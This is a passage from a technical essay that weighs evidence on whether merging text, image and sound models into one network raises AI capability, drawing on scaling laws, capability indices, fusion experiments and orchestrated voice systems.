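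On Epoch AI's version of the index, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, o1 142.7 that December, o3 147.1 the following April and Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 in November 2025. (The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version, which follows the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains.) According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower rate, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken more than two and a half years, nearly as long as the time between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Reinforcement learning may therefore already have raised capability by about a generation without any change in modalities.

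A rise from 130 to 140 on the index need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, just as equal gaps in IQ need not be equal amounts of intelligence. A modest gain from merging could also easily fall within the index's margin of error. For Gemini 3 Pro, that margin runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress.

METR's measure has a unit that people understand, which is time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

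P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, and its researcher David Rein explains what such a figure means in AXRP's episode *47* (2026). The choice of 50 percent makes a large difference. With b = 1, a horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent shrinks to 4 hours at 80 percent.

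METR's figure for the best model in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, was 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies. The measurements have become very noisy because the best models solve nearly everything in METR's test set. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. That thirteenfold range is wider than the eightfold difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

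All three measures rely mainly on text and code, a weakness that matters more for merging than for most improvements. Marcus mentions that the time horizon leaves out tasks such as watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly. A merged system might go from hopeless to excellent at this without changing the text loss or the time horizon. The measures will therefore understate the gain if the release version of the argument is right, but they should reflect it if the learning version is right.

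### Compute-equivalent gain

A common currency would help, and training compute is the obvious candidate. Suppose that text-only models follow the scaling law

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + E,

where C is training compute and E is the lowest possible loss. With compute C they reach a loss of L₀, and a merged model with the same compute reaches a lower loss, L₁, on the same text. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor k by which a developer of text-only models would have to multiply C to get down to L₁:

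A·(kC)^(−α) + E = L₁.

Subtracting E from both sides and dividing by A·C^(−α), which equals L₀ − E, gives k^(−α) = (L₁ − E)/(L₀ − E), and therefore

k = ((L₀ − E)/(L₁ − E))^(1/α).

As a made-up example, if α is 0.1, E is 1.5, and merging lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9, then k = (0.5/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. The 5 percent fall in loss is equivalent to about a ninefold increase in compute. A hundredfold gain would require a loss of about 1.82, and the 640-fold gain of the full GPT-3 to GPT-4 step would require about 1.76.

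The result depends heavily on the floor, E, which nobody knows precisely. In this example, the same fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 would be equivalent to using 2.9 times the compute if the floor were 1.0, and 58 times if it were 1.7. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know the floor for its own data, and that as models approach it, smaller falls in loss will accompany larger gains in ability. Any claim that merging is equivalent to "30 times the compute" should therefore include the fitted curve used to calculate it.

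The curve also assumes that developers divide compute between parameters and data to minimise loss, but commercial developers often don't. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the leading models train on up to 100 times more data than that division would require, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A merged model trained this way needs a text-only control trained the same way.

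It is safer to measure k directly, by fixing the loss and counting the compute needed to reach it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, works this way. The task and hardware stay the same, and only the training method may change. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 recorded improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Each improvement averaged only about 4 percent, so a large speedup can come from many small changes. Researchers could do the same for merging, at least at small sizes, by training the text-only model until it caught up with the merged one.

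Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) to compare improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason in steps, or having it write many answers and choose the best. They estimated that most of these improvements helped more on the relevant benchmark than multiplying training compute by five, and some helped more than multiplying it by twenty. Any further training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original run.

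Since gains of this kind multiply, a twentyfold gain is about two thirds of the way to a hundredfold one. If the estimates are taken at face value, a single cheap technique sometimes delivered more than half of the gain that a new generation gets from added compute, but only on one kind of task. A browser, for example, helps a great deal with obscure facts but very little with a proof. Likewise, even a thousandfold gain on lip-reading from merging modalities would not show a gain on other tasks.

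### How the gain changes with scale

Many improvements do little or even some harm in small models but become valuable in large ones. The original measure left this problem open, and Davidson (2026) addresses it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts gives the same gain as 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. For such improvements, a value of k measured at only one size can mislead.

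The scaling law makes it possible to say when this happens. If merging only lowers A, the two curves keep the same shape and k is the same at every size. If merging raises the exponent from α to α + δ, the loss falls faster as compute grows. Let C₀ be the compute at which merged and text-only models are level. Above it,

k = (C/C₀)^(δ/α).

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, merging has no effect at C₀, but at 100,000 times C₀ it is worth a tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory working near C₀ would find no benefit and might give up on merging. This is the defence people offered for Gato, in mathematical form. If it is right, tests at three or four sizes should show k rising steadily.

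Merging might also lower E, but only for some data. Training on images cannot make plain text less unpredictable, because that unpredictability is a property of the text. The merged model does have a lower floor for a video's soundtrack, because the pictures carry information about the sound. If its loss drops below the separate models' floor, L₁ − E is negative and the equation for k has no solution, so the gain is in effect unlimited. Even such a gain would not amount to a generation if it were on a minor measure, such as predicting the noise of a washing machine.

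### The comparison that would isolate integration

Suppose a laboratory has 2 trillion tokens of text and another trillion tokens of captioned images, video and sound. It trains one merged network with 50 billion parameters on all of it. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, this takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. For the control, it trains one network of 50 billion parameters on the text, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and another of the same size on the rest, using 3 × 10²³. Both systems therefore get the same data and the same compute. The control also includes a router, a small program that chooses a network for each request and carries text and files between them.

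The control has twice as many parameters in total, yet each of its networks uses no more compute per token than the merged one. A fair comparison should preserve this advantage of keeping models separate. The control should also be as good as its designers can make it, with a language model that can send the vision model follow-up queries within the compute that the merged system uses for the same task. If the control is limited to one vague caption, the merged system may win only because the control is badly designed.

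The laboratory needs another control to test the separate question of whether vision and sound improve reasoning. It would spend the whole 9 × 10²³ FLOP training a text-only network on 3 trillion tokens. The merged network might beat the text model trained on 2 trillion tokens but lose to this one. In that case, images and sound would have taught it something useful about text, but less than an extra trillion tokens of text would have. If no more good text exists, the 2-trillion-token model is the fairer comparison, and the case for merging looks better.

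It would also help to train another merged network on the same data, but with the soundtracks swapped between videos. This network gets as much material but can't learn which sights go with which sounds. If its advantage disappears, the pairing was responsible, but if the advantage survives, it may just come from more varied data.

The tests should form two groups. Text-only tests, such as logic puzzles, contracts and programming, show whether merging improves general reasoning. Tests that require several modalities at once, such as the washing-machine repair, show whether processing them jointly removes a limit. The second group should include some tasks where a short description captures everything important and some where it doesn't, because the merged system should have a strong advantage only in the latter.

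### Newer base models and other confounds

Released products almost never meet these conditions. When a company launches a model that takes in more modalities, it has usually also started from a newer pretrained base, added data of every kind, and improved its post-training (the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow pretraining). Any of these changes could produce the whole improvement.

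The newer base has become a much bigger problem during 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it takes about six months to fall by 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a company releases a text-only model in spring and a merged one in autumn, the newer base alone could lower the loss by as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

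People disagree about what caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a similar but less flattering explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects it is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. For a test of merging, the cause matters less than the fact that two models released a few months apart can no longer be compared fairly.

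Post-training can cause the same confusion. In a comment on the index, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached the two companies at different times. METR investigated Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributed most of the recent speedup to AI doing AI research. Under either explanation, if a merged model had happened to arrive at the start of one of these speedups, its gains would have seemed to come from merging modalities.

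Epoch AI found the acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed much of their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of setting. If a merged model improves mainly on the types of task its post-training covered, that training is a likelier explanation than the merger.

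Practice can also distort test results. When researchers gave 56 language models the same practice on two well-known benchmarks, the newer models lost the advantage they had shown over older ones trained with similar compute. The merged system and its control therefore need equal practice with the format of each test.

The possible explanations predict different patterns of results:

| Source of the gain | Tests with text only | Tests needing several modalities | What happens when the control gets the same base, data and post-training |
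|---|---|---|---|
| Learning across modalities | Better | Better | Both gains remain |
| Release of existing ability | No change | Better | The multimodal gain remains |
| Newer base model | Better | Better | Both gains disappear |
| More or better text data | Better | Perhaps better | Both gains disappear |
| Better post-training | Better, with the same pretraining loss | Better where training covered the task | Both gains disappear |

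Higher scores on text-only tests are consistent with four of the five rows, so they can't establish the learning version without the matched control. The release version is easier to recognise, because a better base model can't easily explain a gain on multimodal tests with no change on text tests.

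## Degrees of integration, from exchanged text to a shared network

A matched test needs clear definitions of both the merged system and its control. People use "fully interoperate" to describe both separate programs that send each other text and a single network that handles everything from the microphone to the loudspeaker. Most real systems fit one of four degrees of integration, or a mixture of them: orchestration, late fusion, early fusion, and a unified model that also generates images or sound.

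Suppose someone repairing a washing machine is about to reach behind the drum and asks the assistant, "The power's off, right?" The person's voice wavers because they haven't checked, and a pump that is still running hums faintly in the background. The assistant should tell the person to stop and unplug the machine. It can base that answer on the waver or the hum only if those sounds reach the part of the system that composes the reply.

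### One question, four data paths

Orchestration handles the question with three separate models:

1. A speech recogniser converts the recording into the text "The power's off, right?"
2. A language model takes in the text and writes a reply.
3. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound.

The waver and the hum are lost in step 1. The language model could in principle send the recogniser a follow-up query, but nothing in the transcript gives it a reason to. A better recogniser might add the note "hesitant", but only if its designers had planned for that. Information is also lost when the reply is spoken, because a synthesiser that receives only words has no instruction to make them sound urgent.

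The Socratic Models project of 2022 worked this way with pictures and video. An image model listed the places and objects in a scene, and a language model turned the lists into a description or an answer. HuggingGPT, from 2023, gave the language model more control by having it split a request into subtasks, choose a model for each from written descriptions in an online library, run the models and combine their outputs. That year, Douwe Kiela described to Scientific American a chatbot design that first runs every picture through a captioning program, and guessed that Google's Bard used it. Today's agents follow the same pattern when they write a prompt for an image generator or run a recogniser over a recorded meeting. They can often exchange files as well as words. A file loses nothing in the handoff, but it only helps if the receiving model can process that format.

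In late fusion, vectors replace the transcript. An encoder condenses the recording into a sequence of vectors, a small layer called a projector converts them to the width the language model uses, and the language model processes them alongside its text tokens. If each vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold up to 32,768 bits, compared with at most 15.6 bits for a text token. The vectors therefore have plenty of room for the waver, if the encoder has kept it.

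The encoder may not have kept the information the language model needs. If developers trained it only to transcribe speech, its vectors may contain little about the speaker's mood, which doesn't change the transcript. The roadmap *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) points out that in late-fusion systems such as LLaVA, the corrections computed during training never reach the encoder. This makes training simpler, but it means developers can't use the language model's mistakes to adjust what the encoder keeps.

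Early fusion removes the large encoder. In the version for images that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the system maps patches to vectors, places them among the text tokens and runs everything through one network. Short slices of sound can replace the patches, so the waver and the hum both enter the network. But the training loss in this scheme counts only the text tokens, so the network learns to use a sound only as far as the sound helps it predict words. If the words in its training data rarely depend on a speaker's tone, it may learn to ignore tone.

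A unified model can also produce more than text. It can answer the question with a sharp spoken "Stop!", and its training can reward it for predicting sounds or images as well as words. OpenAI's GPT-4o was an early commercial example. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes a single network that takes in text, audio, images and video and generates text, audio and images. According to the announcement, the previous voice mode, a pipeline of three models, lost tone, background noise and the presence of several speakers from its input, and could not produce laughter, singing or emotion in its output.

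According to the same announcement, the old pipeline took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 at best, making it about 17 times faster than the GPT-4 pipeline. Not all of this speedup came from merging. The two older pipelines had the same number of handoffs, so the 2.6-second difference between them presumably arose because GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was also twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's programming interface, so a pipeline built around it would have been faster too.

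The four degrees are not strictly ordered, because early and late fusion differ in how data enter the network, whereas a unified model is defined by its outputs. Meta's unified models of 2026, for example, generate images but by default use a frozen encoder for image input.

### Words and images from one network

Those models use a scheme from *Transfusion* (2024) that combines two ways of generating data. The network writes text one token at a time, as an ordinary language model does. It produces an image by starting with random noise and removing the noise from all the image's vectors together.

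Tong and colleagues trained it as follows. Let z₀ be the clean vectors for an image, which researchers call latents, and let ε be random noise of the same shape. The training program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀.

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The network receives z_t, t and whatever came before the image, such as a caption, and predicts a velocity v, the direction and distance from the noise to the clean image. The correct answer is z₀ − ε, so the loss is

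L_flow = average of ‖v − (z₀ − ε)‖².

This is called flow matching. For example, suppose the clean value is a single number, 2, the noise is −1 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25, and the correct velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. Moving from −0.25 at a velocity of 3 for the remaining 0.75 gives 2, the clean value.

The total loss is a weighted sum,

L = 1.0 × L_text + 3.0 × L_flow,

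where L_text is the usual next-token loss. The team chose the weights to keep joint training stable.

To generate a picture, the network starts with pure noise and takes 25 small steps, predicting a velocity each time and moving in that direction. A separate, pretrained decoder then turns the finished latents into pixels. During training, the team left out the caption 10 percent of the time so that the network learned to predict with and without one. During generation, the system exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

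Text and images also need different rules for attention. A text token can use only itself and the tokens before it, because a network that had access to the next word in training could copy it. The tokens of one image can all use each other, since the network removes noise from them together. If a 20-token caption comes before a 256-token image, the tenth token of the caption can use 10 tokens, while every image token can use all 276. In a video, the tokens of each frame can use each other and the tokens of earlier frames, but not those of later frames.

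The same attention layers therefore process text and image tokens together, although each kind has some weights of its own. This is close integration, but it involves fewer modalities than the forecast covers. Tong and colleagues used no sound.

### Early and late fusion from scratch

If closer integration made models much more capable, early fusion should beat late fusion at the same compute. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, as part of a study of 457 models. Most had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters and trained on between 250 million and 400 billion tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, those figures imply roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP of training compute, and the upper end is about 3 percent of what GPT-3 used.

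All the models in the main comparison were trained from the first step on text, captioned images, and web pages that contain both text and images. The late-fusion models had a separate image encoder, which started from random weights like the rest of the network. The early-fusion models had only a linear layer to convert image patches into vectors.

Early and late fusion performed about equally well. In both, the average loss scaled as roughly C^(−0.049), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11 percent. Early fusion was slightly ahead in small models, and the gap closed as the models grew. After extra training on questions about images, 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 47.6 percent with early fusion and 46.8 percent with late fusion. The exponents are nearly identical, so there is no sign that either design would do better at larger scale.

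In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) dispute this parity. They trained networks of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters from scratch, counting the compute of every training stage, and tested them on 16 sets of questions about images. At every size, the models without an encoder needed about three times as much compute to match those with one. In one comparison at 1.7 billion parameters, the models without an encoder scored 39.0, against 44.4 for those with one. The gap was widest in reading text and charts, at 25.2 against 38.2. Scores on text-only tests were similar.

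Brown and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. They suspect that Shukor and colleagues trained the encoder with too low a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. They also argue that averaging the loss over text and captions hides a difference in visual performance. The second reason is convincing, because their models had about the same text loss but differed clearly on captions and visual questions.

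Their further experiments suggest that an encoder helps because it reserves some parameters for images. Adding the same number of parameters to the shared network, for both text and images, didn't raise the visual score. But when the team put image-only parameters in the first eight layers of the shared network, without an encoder, the score was 45.0, about the same as with one. Putting the same number in the last eight layers gave only 35.1. So early fusion can match late fusion as long as the network's early layers process images separately. Developers haven't settled on a design. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, then gave Inkling 2 Small an encoder with 292 million parameters.

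Whichever team is right, a factor of three is small compared with the roughly 640-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4: about a sixth of that step on a logarithmic scale. It also applies only to visual questions and favours the less integrated design.

### When images enter the training

Researchers also use "late fusion" to mean adding images late in training. Most developers have built multimodal systems this way, by finishing a language model and then teaching it to handle pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Oxford, tests how much the delay matters.

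Each network in the study's main timing experiment trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training began with 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text alone, and the rest were an equal mix of text and images. Networks that were given images later were worse at generating images and at answering most kinds of visual question. A longer text-only phase improved text ability, but the gains flattened between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

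This experiment varies both when images are introduced and how much of each kind of data the network receives. The network that started with 800 billion tokens of text received only 100 billion image tokens, compared with 500 billion for the network that had both from the start, so some of its visual weakness must come from having less visual data. It also received 900 billion text tokens instead of 500 billion, which makes its modest gain on text more surprising.

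The study's second comparison holds the amount of data fixed. The researchers trained two mixture-of-experts models of 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each. One received images from the start, while the other received none for the first 60 percent of training and then the same total in a denser mix. The model that started with images scored 52.9 percent on text tests, against 51.8 for the other, and 41.4 on visual questions, against 40.7. The model that received images later did slightly better at reading text and charts, 26.2 against 25.2, and on one test of image generation. With equal data, then, the delay lowered scores by about one point on average, and some of that could be chance because each model was trained only once.

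In other experiments, models also scored higher when images were introduced earlier in training. Brown and colleagues held the number of image examples fixed and trained on text alone for the first 25 to 75 percent of the run, which clearly lowered scores on visual questions. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) compares two ways to train vision-language models (VLMs): adding images 80 percent of the way through pretraining and adding them to a finished language model. In a model with 1 billion parameters, starting earlier improved scores by an average of 2 percent across six tasks.

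*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also tests the order of training. The researchers split training into separate stages for language, image understanding and image generation, and tried all six orders. None matched joint training on visual tasks, not even those that began with vision, as children do. The networks tended to lose earlier skills while learning later ones. Mixing in 12.5 percent of data from earlier stages helped a little, but joint training stayed well ahead.

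The researchers attribute the effect of delay to what they call "vision laziness". A network that is already good at text can often predict a caption or an answer from the surrounding words, so training puts less pressure on it to use the picture. To look for this inside the networks, they took language models already trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half of them visual. The part of the network reserved for images started from random weights in every model. In models with more initial text training, this part produced weaker signals, both during training and in use, and the finished network directed less of its attention to the image tokens. The vectors for the special tokens marking the beginning and end of an image were also smaller.

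The attention result is the most direct evidence, since weak signals can still carry information. None of the four measurements proves that laziness caused the lower scores. But the shortcut does exist, because a model can get a fair number of the visual questions right from the wording alone. In a control by Brown and colleagues, a model trained only on text, with every image blanked out, still scored 28 on them.

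These findings are compatible with those of Shukor and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. Shukor and colleagues changed how images enter the network, and trained both of their designs on images from the first step. In the timing experiments, images always entered the same way, by default through a frozen encoder, and only the start of training on images varied. Even the network trained on images from the beginning was a late-fusion model by Shukor's definition, because it had a separate encoder. The two studies suggest that training the modalities together matters more than removing the encoder.

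### When a lower caption loss doesn't help

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) complicates the case for an early start. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui trained models on a fixed budget of text and captioned images, changing only how much of the text came first. The table shows their results for a model with 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and MME tests whether it can recognise what is in a picture.

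| Share of text before the first image | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.966 | 3.03 | 48.6% | 70.6% |
| One eighth | 0.960 | 3.04 | 48.0% | 70.6% |
| Half | 0.930 | 3.08 | 47.0% | 71.2% |
| Three quarters | 0.903 | 3.16 | 45.7% | 70.9% |
| All | 0.871 | 5.85 | 31.4% | 68.4% |

The later the images came in training, the better the model predicted captions, but its scores on visual tests showed no consistent trend. The lower caption loss therefore doesn't contradict the Meta and Oxford results, since it isn't a measure of visual ability. A model trained on many captions in its last stage becomes good at predicting caption-like text, but answering questions about pictures takes more than that.

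The last row is an extreme case because the final stage contained no text-only data, which developers normally include, and the model lost much of its language ability. In the other rows, text loss still got steadily worse with later starts. The caption advantage of the latest start over the earliest shrank from 0.159 in a model with 300 million parameters to 0.095 in the billion-parameter model, while the harm to text stayed about the same. Liew and colleagues conclude that starting early is better, increasingly so as models get larger.

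### Joining finished systems or training one

The forecast can describe two different projects. Taken literally, making existing systems fully interoperate means connecting trained networks, either by having them exchange text or by adding projectors and training for a fairly short time. The other project is to train one network from scratch on every modality together.

Connecting finished systems mainly gives a capable language model access to more of the world, which is the release version of the argument. It is less likely to produce the new reasoning ability expected under the learning version, because each network has already developed its internal methods separately and a strong language model can keep relying on text.

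Joint training is a fairer test of whether learning from several modalities together raises capability, but it gives up the compute already spent on training a language model. Shukor and colleagues compared training from scratch with starting from a language model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might have needed as many as 1 trillion to catch up on text and on web pages that combine text and images. Adding images before the language model finishes training is a compromise that takes less compute.

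So far, the measured advantage of joint training over late joining with equal data is a point or two on tests, far less than the gain from a new generation of language models. But the experiments were small and covered only text and images. A model with 1.5 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, like the mixture-of-experts models in the timing study, takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, around a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. The results can't rule out a larger effect at the scale of the leading models or with sound and video, but they show no sign of one.

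### The case for orchestration

In July 2026, OpenAI moved part of its voice product away from a single model. The previous system, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated sound in one network. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a replacement in which one model listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to another model, initially GPT-5.5.

Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe a system in which sound flows continuously between the user and the voice model. When a conversation starts, a server opens a session with the reasoning model and loads the context so that it's ready when needed. If the voice model delegates a question, the request takes a separate route, and the voice model keeps the conversation going until it can bring in the answer. A slow web search can therefore delay the answer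 without interrupting the speech.

Gato's whole network had to be small so that it could control a robot quickly. GPT-Live avoids this limitation because the part that has to react within a fraction of a second can be small, while the part that reasons can be as large and slow as the problem requires.

Developers can also replace one part without retraining the other. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), by September they could connect the same voice model to GPT-6 Astra or to another company's model. They could use a cheaper model for booking appointments and keep Astra for difficult complaints. A fully merged system would need new training to benefit from a better reasoning model, and an even better one might be available by then.

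*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports OpenAI's results for GPT-Live at its high reasoning setting. GPT-Live scored 84.2 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for obscure facts, it scored 75.2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent. People also preferred its conversation about three quarters of the time.

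These figures compare a new product with an old one, so they don't show that orchestration beats merging. A fair test would compare orchestration with a single voice model built on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI published no such comparison. The two tests also suit orchestration unusually well, because words can express everything that matters in a science question or a web search.

GPT-Live is only partly orchestrated. OpenAI kept listening and speaking, which depend on timing and tone, in one network and separated out the slower reasoning. The language-learning company Speak found that the new voice model interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than earlier systems that waited for each speaker to finish, so closer integration helped with listening and speaking.

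This division could work well for the person behind the washing machine. The voice model receives the waver and the hum directly and can say "Stop!" on its own. But if it queries a text-only reasoning model about which part is making the noise, it first has to describe the hum in words.

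## Whether learning one modality improves another

A network that receives the hum of a pump directly can use it in its answer. Training on such sounds may or may not also improve the network at other tasks, such as following the manual or reasoning about a contract. The learning version of the argument requires this improvement, since its third premise is that joint training teaches something new and its fourth is that the benefit extends to general reasoning. Researchers call it cross-modal transfer when training on one modality improves another. The opposite is modality competition, in which one modality does worse because another takes up part of the network's capacity.

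### Competition that shrinks with scale

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to describe both effects with one scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters, turning images and speech into tokens from fixed vocabularies. They counted two kinds of data as separate modalities if a model trained on one had at least three times its usual perplexity on the other. By this test, program code and written chemical formulas are modalities too.

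For a network of N parameters that trains on equal amounts of two modalities, Dᵢ and Dⱼ, their law is

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β.

The part in brackets is the average loss of two separate models of the same size, each trained on its own data. C is the most that training on both modalities together can reduce this loss, and the last two terms represent competition between the modalities. Merging lowers the loss below the average when C is larger than the two competition terms together. Every pair of modalities has its own values of C, A, B, α and β.

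Suppose C is 0.05 for some pair of modalities. In a small model, the competition terms might add up to 0.08, so merging raises the average loss by 0.03. In a model large enough to shrink those terms to 0.02, merging lowers the average loss by 0.03. Any pair with a positive C therefore crosses what the team calls the competition barrier once the model is large enough. Researchers had already found a similar pattern with languages, where small models that learn many languages do worse in each, and the drop in performance is smaller in larger models.

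Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that competition between speech and text would disappear at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. The model they trained at that size clearly beat the separate speech and text models. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 3 percent of GPT-3's training compute. If the prediction carries over to other designs, the leading models passed this threshold years ago.

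That result supports the law but gives only limited support to the forecast. The formula averages the two losses, so it doesn't show which modality gained. Under the formula, merging can't lower the average loss by more than C, however large the model becomes. Speech and text are also an unusually favourable pair, because speech consists of words.

### Text prediction with and without images

Researchers can test whether other modalities improve a model's performance on text by keeping the text data fixed and adding data from those modalities. Tong and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 520 billion tokens of web text. They trained others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included robot navigation.

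The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. On web text that no model had trained on, the model with added video did slightly better than the text-only model, the one trained on the full mixture did slightly worse, and the one with captioned images did worst. On Notes, an in-house collection less similar to the training text, all the merged models did somewhat worse relative to the text-only one.

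The team attributes the harm to the captions rather than the pictures. Captions are text, but they read very differently from ordinary web pages. Captions that another model had rewritten scored as less similar in meaning to the web text than captions taken from the web, and they harmed text prediction more. Raw video, which has no captions, did no harm. This is good evidence that training on pictures need not make a model worse at language. It also gives little support to the idea that learning one modality improves another, since half a trillion tokens of visual data taught the network very little that helped it predict text.

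Tong and colleagues also compared merged and text-only models at 10²¹ FLOP, which makes it possible to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted curves of the form L = A·C^(−α) + E but give no values for the constants, so the exponent has to come from elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues' fit for text has an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor. The formula for the gain then reduces to

k = (L₀/L₁)^(1/0.05) = (L₀/L₁)²⁰.

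The dense networks either use all their parameters for both text and images or keep one fixed set for each. Among these networks, the text-only model had a perplexity of 13.6 and the merged model had 13.3. Their losses were ln 13.6 ≈ 2.610 and ln 13.3 ≈ 2.588, and k is about 1.2.

| Network | Test text | Text-only perplexity | Merged perplexity | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Web text | 13.6 | 13.3 | 1.2-fold gain |
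| Dense | Notes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 1.03-fold gain |
| Mixture of experts | Web text | 12.0 | 12.3 | 1.2-fold cost |

The choice of curve makes little difference here. With the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, and its steeper exponent of about 0.15, the two results on web text are still a gain and a reduction of about 1.2-fold each. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.2-fold gain is about 3 percent of the 640-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Whether merging helped or hurt depended on the network's design, so the safest reading is that it had no clear effect on text.

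The comparison also depends on what the 10²¹ FLOP includes. Tong and colleagues applied the usual rule to the active parameters, but they don't say whether the merged model's total covers its image tokens or the frozen image encoder. If it covers the image tokens, the merged model matched the text-only one with perhaps half the text, which would be impressive because halving the text compute should raise a perplexity of 13.6 to about 14.9. But in the 520-billion-token experiment, the models had equal amounts of text and did about equally well, so the total more likely covers the text alone. In that case, the merged model used more compute overall, perhaps twice as much. Training on text alone with twice the compute should give a perplexity of about 12.4, clearly better than 13.3.

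A model can also improve with little change in its perplexity on web text. Suppose one token in 200 depends on understanding how objects move, and training on video lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.5, a large drop. The average loss then falls by only 0.0025, about a ninth of the difference between the dense models. Most of the average comes from grammar, names and common phrases, so a model could become much better at spatial reasoning without a visible change. A broad gain in reasoning, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would be easier to detect, because the loss also fell between those two models.

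### Transfer from language to vision

Transfer from text to images is easy to find. Tong and colleagues trained a grid of models on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion text tokens and the same range of image tokens. For any fixed number of image tokens, adding text improved image generation, as measured by loss and by GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches the objects, colours and counts in the prompt. Adding images barely affected performance on text when the amount of text was fixed.

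They found something similar for answering questions about pictures. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions with their answers. Others trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video, captioned images or plain text. All of these did better than the first model, with a fifth as much data on the task itself. The total number of tokens was the same, so the benefit didn't come from longer training. Part of it may have come from avoiding repetition, since the first model probably saw the same questions many times.

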